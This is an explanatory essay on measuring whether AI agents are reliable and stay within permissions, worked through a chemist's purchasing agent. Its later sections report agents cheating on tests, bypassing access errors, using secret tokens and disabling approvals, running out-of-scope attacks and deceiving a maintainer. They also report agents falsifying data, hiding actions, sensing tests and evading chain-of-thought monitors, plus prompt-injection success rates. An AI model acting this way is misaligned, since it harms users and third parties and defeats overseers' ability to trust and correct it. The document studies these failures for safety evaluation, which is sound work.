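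The case for employee-style controls rests mostly on professional judgement and experience with people, and there is so far little direct evidence that they reduce harm from agents. The chief chemist can still use some of these controls. She could let the agent read the coating's test records unattended, have a purchasing clerk approve each order, and require a technician in the room whenever the robot moves. Each permission would specify the model version she had tested. The clerk should be a person, or at least a different model, because a second copy of the research agent could overlook a bad invoice that the first one missed.

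## Evidence that an agent is reliable enough

The chief chemist is considering letting the research agent place its orders without the purchasing clerk, and she wants to know how often it would get one wrong. A test gives her the number of runs and failures, which she has to turn into a claim about orders the agent has not placed yet.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Suppose engineers give the agent 300 test orders and it makes no mistakes. This doesn't show that its failure rate is zero, because an agent that fails once in every 1,000 orders would pass the same test 74% of the time. What the engineers can work out is how high the true rate could be before a clean result became implausible. If the agent fails at rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

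(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the bound is 1%, so an agent that passed could still fail ten times in 1,000 uses. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 clean runs, and 0.01% requires 30,000.

One failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. If engineers fix the fault that caused a failure, the repaired agent is a different agent, so they should restart the count from zero instead of just deleting the failed run.

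The 95% means that an agent with a true failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test. It doesn't mean that an agent that passed has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%, because that chance also depends on how many bad agents people test. A company that tested 20 agents, each with a failure rate of exactly 1%, should expect about one to pass.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. METR runs an agent six times on each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the engineers did the same, their 300 runs would cover only 50 different orders. An agent that always handled the same order in the same way would then have passed only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be 6%.

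Real agents fall somewhere in between. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's results on similar tasks also tend to match. METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical review of METR's data. A tester who can do 300 runs usually learns more from 300 different orders than from repeating fewer orders, though repeats show which orders the agent handles inconsistently.

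### How errors compound

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right has only about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of completing 1,000 steps without an error. To complete 99% of such runs without an error, it could make only about one error per 100,000 steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

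This calculation assumes that errors are independent and go uncorrected. An agent that writes code can often run it, see that it fails and fix it. If the agent catches and fixes nine errors out of ten, about 90% of its 1,000-step runs will end with no errors left. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, notes that models told to reconsider their answers sometimes replace correct ones with wrong ones. It recommends that testers count these changes as well as the corrections.

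Errors can also lead to more errors. The same paper cites experiments in which researchers gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed. Among models that did not reason before answering, earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps, but Qwen3, with its reasoning mode on, was still fairly accurate at its hundredth turn. When errors cluster, the average error rate per step is a poor guide to how whole runs will go. If an agent averages one error per 1,000 steps but makes its errors in bursts of ten, about 90% of 1,000-step runs will have no errors, and the others will be badly wrong.

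Testing complete tasks is therefore safer than testing each step and multiplying the success rates. A complete test order includes any build-up of errors or recovery from them, and the rule of three applies directly to the results.

### Rates too low to test

For some failures, even one in 100,000 would be too many. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how much driving it would take to show how safe driverless cars are. On US roads, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about 12.5 years. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, measuring that rate to within 20% would take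 about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers takes fewer test miles for more common accidents. Police reports recorded about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. That would be little evidence about deaths unless the cars that avoid injuries also avoid fatal crashes. Similarly, requiring a minimum test mileage for a permit can screen out poor systems without showing that the rest are as safe as human drivers.

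Testing software agents is faster than test driving, but METR's full evaluation of about 1,000 runs still usually takes at least one to two weeks. If an agent passed every run, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.3%, even on the generous assumption that the runs were independent.

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with other methods, including simulation, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies. Testers of AI agents can also concentrate on difficult cases, such as two products with nearly identical names. This finds faults sooner, but to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate on difficult cases, testers need to know how often those cases arise.

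Adding a separate check can also reduce the testing needed. If the agent gets one order in 100 wrong and the check catches 99 of every 100 wrong orders, one bad order in 10,000 gets through. Testers could support the first figure with 300 orders that the agent handled without a mistake, and the second with 300 deliberately faulty orders that the check caught. Testing the two together would take 30,000 orders without a mistake. Testing them separately works only if the faulty orders resemble the mistakes the agent makes.

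Technical limits, such as a spending cap, can remove the need for some of this evidence, because testing a cap is much easier than predicting what the agent will do.

### METR's time horizons

Developers and journalists often describe an agent's ability with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To measure it, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks, Nguyen and Fithian report, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. METR then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a curve:

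log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, *α* reflects the agent's general ability and *β* is how steeply *p* falls each time *t* doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them. METR finds that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

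Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, which means it failed one in five tasks of that length, far too many for a purchasing clerk. Those two points determine the curve relating task length to success rate, and extending it gives a 90% horizon of about seven minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven seconds.

The last two figures are only arithmetic, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after it measured Opus 4.5. But the steep fall shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to performance at the success rates unsupervised work requires.

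The horizons also allow a rough check on the simple theory of compounding. If an agent had the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, so the theory predicts an 80% horizon of 18 minutes, close to the METR figure of about 20 that *The Ineliminable Anchor* gives. For Opus 4.5, the theory predicts 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 that METR measured.

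One possible explanation is that Opus 4.5 fails at certain tasks however short they are, and succeeds at others however long. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's runs, argues that a horizon curve alone can't show how often an agent goes wrong within a task. Success rates may fall as tasks get longer, either because errors build up or because long tasks more often contain something the agent can't do. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these causes, but only under assumptions that METR's data don't confirm. If errors build up, the chemist can divide her work into shorter pieces, but if some jobs are beyond the agent, she has to find out which ones.

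A time horizon also counts every failure equally, so an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck scores the same as one that deletes the project.

### Newer measurements

Recent models do so well on METR's tasks that the tasks no longer measure them precisely. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR had little evidence for setting an upper limit because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. In May 2026, METR warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

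The next month, METR (2026) had a different problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it.

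| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The first treatment makes sense for someone deciding on a grant, because a company that asks for working code gains nothing from code that only passes the tests. The cheating is also evidence about the model's conduct. METR noted that OpenAI had found further incidents while monitoring internal use, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour.

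*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That claim is third-hand, and without a success rate and a confidence interval it can't guide decisions about what resources or autonomy to give an agent.

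The agents did worse on work that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

### From test tasks to real work

Test tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that generally make them easier. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, highlights several that METR itself had listed: a computer can score every task, no other agents take part, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have serious consequences in few of them. The research agent's purchases differ from test tasks in all these ways. Suppliers may reply late or through their own software agents, the budget is fixed, and a technician who has mixed the wrong solvent into a sample can't remove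 it.

Companies have begun to publish results from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A company that relied on the average would give agents too little freedom to monitor training runs and too much to write serving code.

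What a company counts as success also matters, because a successful task may still have needed human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier figures, for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that projections in the style of METR's chart are 41 times too long for Google's tasks and 33 times too long for OpenAI's. But he and METR measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might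 work up to ten times faster. He also projected the METR-style figures from a general index of AI capability, because METR had not measured these models directly. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A result can also stop applying when the agent changes. METR tests a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work, so the score applies to that combination. Clean runs from before a change of model or tools therefore can't support a bound for the agent now in use. Changes to the test can also affect the score. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and the estimates changed, although most stayed within their earlier confidence intervals.

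The inference is weakest for tasks longer than any in the test. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the relationship between length and difficulty changes within the tested range, it can't safely be assumed to stay constant beyond it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematics problems, likewise treats horizons as summaries of performance on one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model. Two days of successful tests on hour-long jobs would be poor evidence that the research agent can manage a two-day project.

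### The $2,000 for supplies

Suppose the research agent spends its $2,000 on 20 orders of about $100 each. The chemist first defines a failure as the wrong product, grade, quantity or address, or a price above the quote. Engineers then build copies of the suppliers' websites and write 300 different orders, some with discontinued items or prices that change at checkout. If the agent gets all 300 right, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% per order.

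Over 20 orders, a 1% failure rate gives an 18% chance of at least one mistake. The expected number of bad orders is 0.2, so if each one wastes $100, the expected loss is $20. If the clerk spent ten minutes on each order, that would take more than three hours and probably cost more than $20. On these figures, the tests would justify letting the agent buy gloves and glassware unattended.

They would not justify it if the agent were choosing a solvent and the wrong one could start a fire. An acceptable error rate might then be 0.01% or lower. Showing that would take at least 30,000 tests without an error, which is much more work than ten minutes of the clerk's time.

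The real orders are too few to replace the tests, because 20 orders without an error only support an upper bound of about 14% on the error rate, but they can still show that the tests were unrealistic. The chemist could have the clerk review all 20 orders the first time and record each one that needed correcting. If the true error rate were 1%, two or more errors would occur less than 2% of the time. Two corrections would be good reason to keep the clerk and find out what the 300 test orders had left out.

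## Evidence that an agent stays within its permissions

The research agent could place all 300 test orders correctly and still be unsafe with the company's money. Suppose a supplier's website rejects a purchase because it would take the agent over its $2,000 limit, and the agent then finds the purchasing clerk's password in a shared folder. No number of correct orders can show whether the agent will leave the password alone, because that depends on its conduct, not on its ability to use the password.

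Tests of ability can still show how much damage an agent could do if it misbehaved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and told models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Because AISI told the models to attack, their success is no evidence that they would attack a network without being asked. But it does mean that security controls would stop the Astra models less often than Sol if they tried to get past them.

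### Simulated workplaces

The most direct way to study an agent's conduct is to give it an ordinary task, limit what it is allowed to do, and watch how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that placed models in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Testers ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions telling the agent when to stop and get the user's approval.

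| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

Written instructions helped Sol a great deal with transactions but made no clear difference to how often Astra leaked data. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so the comparison between the two models is more informative than the rates themselves, which don't predict how often either model would misbehave in an ordinary office.

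Whether an agent respects a limit also depends on the form the limit takes. In another test, when the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" error at the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. When a second model had reviewed an action and refused it, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. This may be because Astra treats a refusal as a decision and an error message as a technical problem to solve. The chief chemist should therefore test the research agent with the exact message her database returns when it blocks a file.

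OpenAI also tried to estimate how its models behave in everyday work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had Sol and Astra each complete that step with simulated tools. A monitoring model then flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

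Some of Astra's flagged actions are very close to what a permission grant is meant to prevent. When a user asked why a service was sending duplicate notifications, Astra extracted the service's secret token and used it to read messages. When another user asked for a helper that runs hourly to look after failing code checks, Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement that each action be approved. Neither user had asked for these actions, and both runs could have passed a test that only checked whether the job got done.

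Agents can also overstep in jobs unrelated to security. Irregular, a security testing firm, built a network for a fictional company whose agents researched documents, helped with writing and maintained backups. In some situations, the agents attacked the company's own systems.

### Tests by outsiders

A developer's tests cover the failures its staff have thought of, so outside testers such as AISI may find others. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, July 2026) reported that every model AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks had tried to cheat at least some of the time, by taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. Sol, one of the models tested, did so in 12.6% of tests.

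AISI then tested Astra before its public release, simulating difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other models generated the responses to everything Astra did, so it could not reach any real systems. AISI had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compromising outside software to reach its target. Nobody had requested this, and the software was out of scope. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

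Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. In earlier results from AISI's test, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly ruled it out. The first rate is 12%, well below 29.2%, so the two sets of results may come from different versions of the test and shouldn't be combined. Two in 500 is still a high rate for attacks on strangers, since an agent that failed that often and did ten such tasks a day would commit one about every 25 days.

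An approval prompt is a weak safeguard if nobody is there to answer it. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI had run a similar test with the opposite result. It gave models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier, out-of-bounds route to an answer. Sol attacked that route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Both tests examined whether a model would leave its scope when a security task became too hard, yet Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and much more dangerous in AISI's. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks. A company deciding what to grant an agent would need a test that closely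 resembles its own work, and even then a small change in the setting might change the result.

Outsiders can also test whether a stranger could take control of an agent. Gray Swan, another testing firm, used 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The research agent will read suppliers' web pages, so such an attack could put the $2,000 at risk even if the agent would never overstep its permissions on its own.

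### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Simulated attacks leave some doubt about what a model would do to real people. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had attacked real targets during one of its tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Staff had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

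Agents overstepped their permissions in ten of 122 runs (8%), but the rate varied widely between models. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Treating the runs as separate trials would therefore understate the uncertainty in the estimated rate.

The conditions probably made misconduct more likely. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to succeed as intended. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not specifically forbid using the internet against outsiders or deceiving people. The agents did not reliably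 treat what the instructions left out as forbidden, so the chemist's grant is right to rule out customer files explicitly.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. The agents targeted real people, which strengthens AISI's evidence about their conduct, but few companies would give an agent a hacking task, an open internet connection and no filters, so the evidence is weak in that respect.

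### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness makes a clean test record weaker evidence, since the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test. A model may recognise a test from an invented company name or a suspiciously neat task. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that, from inside a sealed test environment, identified AISI by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

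Testers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions this in its written reasoning. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra did so 9.6% of the time and Sol 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found much higher rates in its more artificial scenarios. Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At Astra's highest setting, the rate was 50.6%. These figures are best read as minimums, because a model could recognise a test without writing that down.

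Suppose the chemist runs 300 tests in which the information the research agent is looking for is in a forbidden customer file, and the agent never opens one. The rule of three puts the upper bound on its rate of misconduct at 1%. If the agent recognised half of the tests and behaved well whenever it did, only the other 150 are evidence of its normal conduct, and the bound rises to 2%. If it recognised all of them, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. She can't choose between these conclusions without knowing how often the agent recognised a test, and its written remarks identify only some of those cases.

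Apollo was similarly cautious about its own results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, given Astra's awareness and only three days of testing. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass.

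When OpenAI excluded every replayed task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Those tasks therefore can't explain the whole improvement, though the models may have recognized other tests without saying so.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that believes its environment is simulated may attack a simulated company when it would leave a real one alone, and AISI considers this the main limitation of its 29.2% result. This offers limited reassurance because models are not good at telling simulated environments from real ones. In earlier security incidents, models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration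 mistake had connected it to the real internet.

Testers have tried to address the problem by making tests more realistic. OpenAI's replay starts from real work. To check its realism, OpenAI showed a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This approach suits ordinary tasks for which a company already has records. It is less useful for rare, high-stakes situations, which matter most for a large grant.

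AISI based its Astra test on real incidents, so it knew that at least some models would misbehave in similar conditions. It believes testers could do this on a much larger scale. But such tests look for failures that have already happened, and Help Net Security quotes AISI as calling the detection of new ones "an urgent and open technical question". Developers can also train a model to avoid a published failure without changing whatever caused it. OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to match its own planted-route test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks.

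### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another model, can read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, which can help to separate a mistake from a deliberate choice. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. In AISI's simulations, Astra frequently discussed in its reasoning what was in scope before going out of scope anyway, so it had not simply overlooked the limit.

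But a monitor can only use what the model writes. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that Astra's reasoning was a less reliable guide to its behaviour than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected, and when they asked it to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

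The system card reports that in one test, telling Astra that a monitor was present could lead it to shorten its reasoning, and the monitor then occasionally missed what it was doing. Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning, and AISI's results suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs inside innocent-looking text, and therefore thinks evasion may be largely limited to misconduct simple enough to need no written reasoning.

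Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which people asked Astra to evade, so it shows that Astra can evade, not that it is inclined to. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall than Sol. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks by examining the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could be due to missed misconduct. This is less of a concern for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI says a monitor could usually recognise without the reasoning, than for subtle ones.

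OpenAI now monitors both reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools, inside and outside the company. It regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. It says that if later models decline in the same way, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Claims about how well monitors work also need checking, because the way testers select attacks can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading, as AISI showed in a case study published in November 2026.

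### The model's internal states

If a model's words become less informative, researchers can examine its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can record these while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. A probe might detect that a model is being deceptive, or has recognised a test, even when the model never says so. Researchers can also suppress the activations associated with recognising a test and run the test again. If the model behaves worse, it probably behaved well before partly because it knew it was being tested.

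Researchers usually train probes on deception that they have staged, so a probe may detect something peculiar to the staging. As with the polygraph, there may be no way to check whether its flags are correct in real use. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not have. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring, among other alternatives to reading a model's reasoning. For now, evidence from internal states can strengthen or weaken a case based on behaviour, but it can't replace that case.

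### Records from real use

Some misconduct appears only after an agent has been working for a while. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour review before wider internal use. The most concerning behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use, because a short review could not easily reproduce long tasks on connected systems.

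METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some incidents, agents broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra privileges, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information.

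The 44 incidents prove that agents from major developers do these things, and testers can recreate the situations. They don't show how often agents misbehave, because that also depends on how many tasks the agents were given. The rate would be about one in 227 if the incidents came from 10,000 tasks, but about one in 2.3 million if they came from 100 million. The count also can't show which developer's agents behave best, since one company may run more agents than another or search its logs more carefully.

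Public reports are even harder to interpret. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project backed by the UK government, collects cases of AI misbehaviour that people post on X. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. Agents may have behaved worse in July, but people may also have used them more. OpenAI's agents also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that month, and the news may have prompted people to look for similar behaviour and post about it.

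*Reward Hacking in the Wild*, another collection, has 3,607 reports, which it labels as unverified. According to the collection's front page, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe. Because people chose what to report, a company can't use that percentage to estimate how likely its own agent is to cause severe harm.

Even a developer's own count of the organisations its models might have affected depends on how thoroughly it looks. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that in late September OpenAI said it had notified dozens of such organisations, and that it later raised the number to more than 100. The number rose because OpenAI sent more notifications as it reviewed past activity, so the increase is not evidence that its agents were getting worse.

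A systematic search gives better evidence. Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This makes it less likely that Anthropic missed a similar case, provided Claude recognises misconduct by other copies of Claude. All four incidents happened when a faulty test gave Claude internet access it should not have had. The chance that Claude will overstep when it gets the opportunity should therefore be estimated from the number of runs with that fault, not from the 9.2 million flagged transcripts.

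The chemist can keep this kind of record for the research agent by having her database log every time it refuses the agent a file, then checking what the agent does next. If the agent is refused 200 times and never tries to get around a refusal, the upper bound on the rate at which it tries is 1.5%, as long as the refusals are varied enough to count as separate trials. She would learn almost nothing from a month without incidents if the agent was never refused a file in that time.

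## How AI developers decide

Before the chief chemist can give the research agent access to anything, the company that built its model has to decide whether to keep training the model, whether to let its own staff use it and whether to sell it. The largest developers publish their rules for these decisions in frontier safety frameworks, which deal with severe harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), written to meet new legal requirements, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

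### From test results to a release

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets two capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or limit use). When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it explained that a model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, while one at the Critical level could open new ones. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity could, with little or no human guidance, find unknown flaws in secure systems or attack well-protected targets.

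OpenAI may train a model at the High level without special safeguards but must have them before deploying it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because a model that can break into secure systems might do so from the computers used to train it.

Test scores alone rarely show whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets warning scores in advance. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score does not prove the model has it, because the tests only approximate the real task. Even a low score is limited evidence, since someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools. OpenAI therefore also considers outside tests and attacks by human experts before making an overall judgement. It has sometimes treated a model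 as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's safety leaders, then reviews the safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process. If the leaders accept the remaining risk, the company has to record its reasons and any foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold.

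GPT-6 Astra went through this process, from first warning to first release, in less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then required its strictest isolation for all work on Astra and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. Many jobs had to stop until engineers could move them to more secure systems, and the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level in early September. On 3 September, it started releasing Astra to selected organisations, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that paying ChatGPT users would follow within days.

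Reaching the Critical level therefore does not prevent a release if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework requires them to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the 2025 version did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. A reviewer could follow the framework while accepting a 1% chance of failure, or while insisting on 0.01%.

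OpenAI now considers the framework out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

### Use inside the company

A developer's employees may work with a model every day long before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (use by employees for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each new stage. During research, the model runs in a sealed environment without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees can give it access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家.

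An agent working inside OpenAI has access to the company's own systems that a customer's agent would never have. It can also affect later models, because it may write the code researchers use to train and test them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (2026) reports that the share of OpenAI's computing power that went to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold over six months. Some employees also work with model versions that lack the public product's guardrails, because they can't measure a model's dangerous abilities if it refuses to use them.

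Outsiders see much less of how a developer uses a model internally. They cannot test or complain about a model they do not know exists, and a developer may bring in external testers only after its staff are using the model widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported finishing its external tests on cyber-offence and deceptive behaviour before broad internal use, while another reported finishing its external tests only afterwards. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

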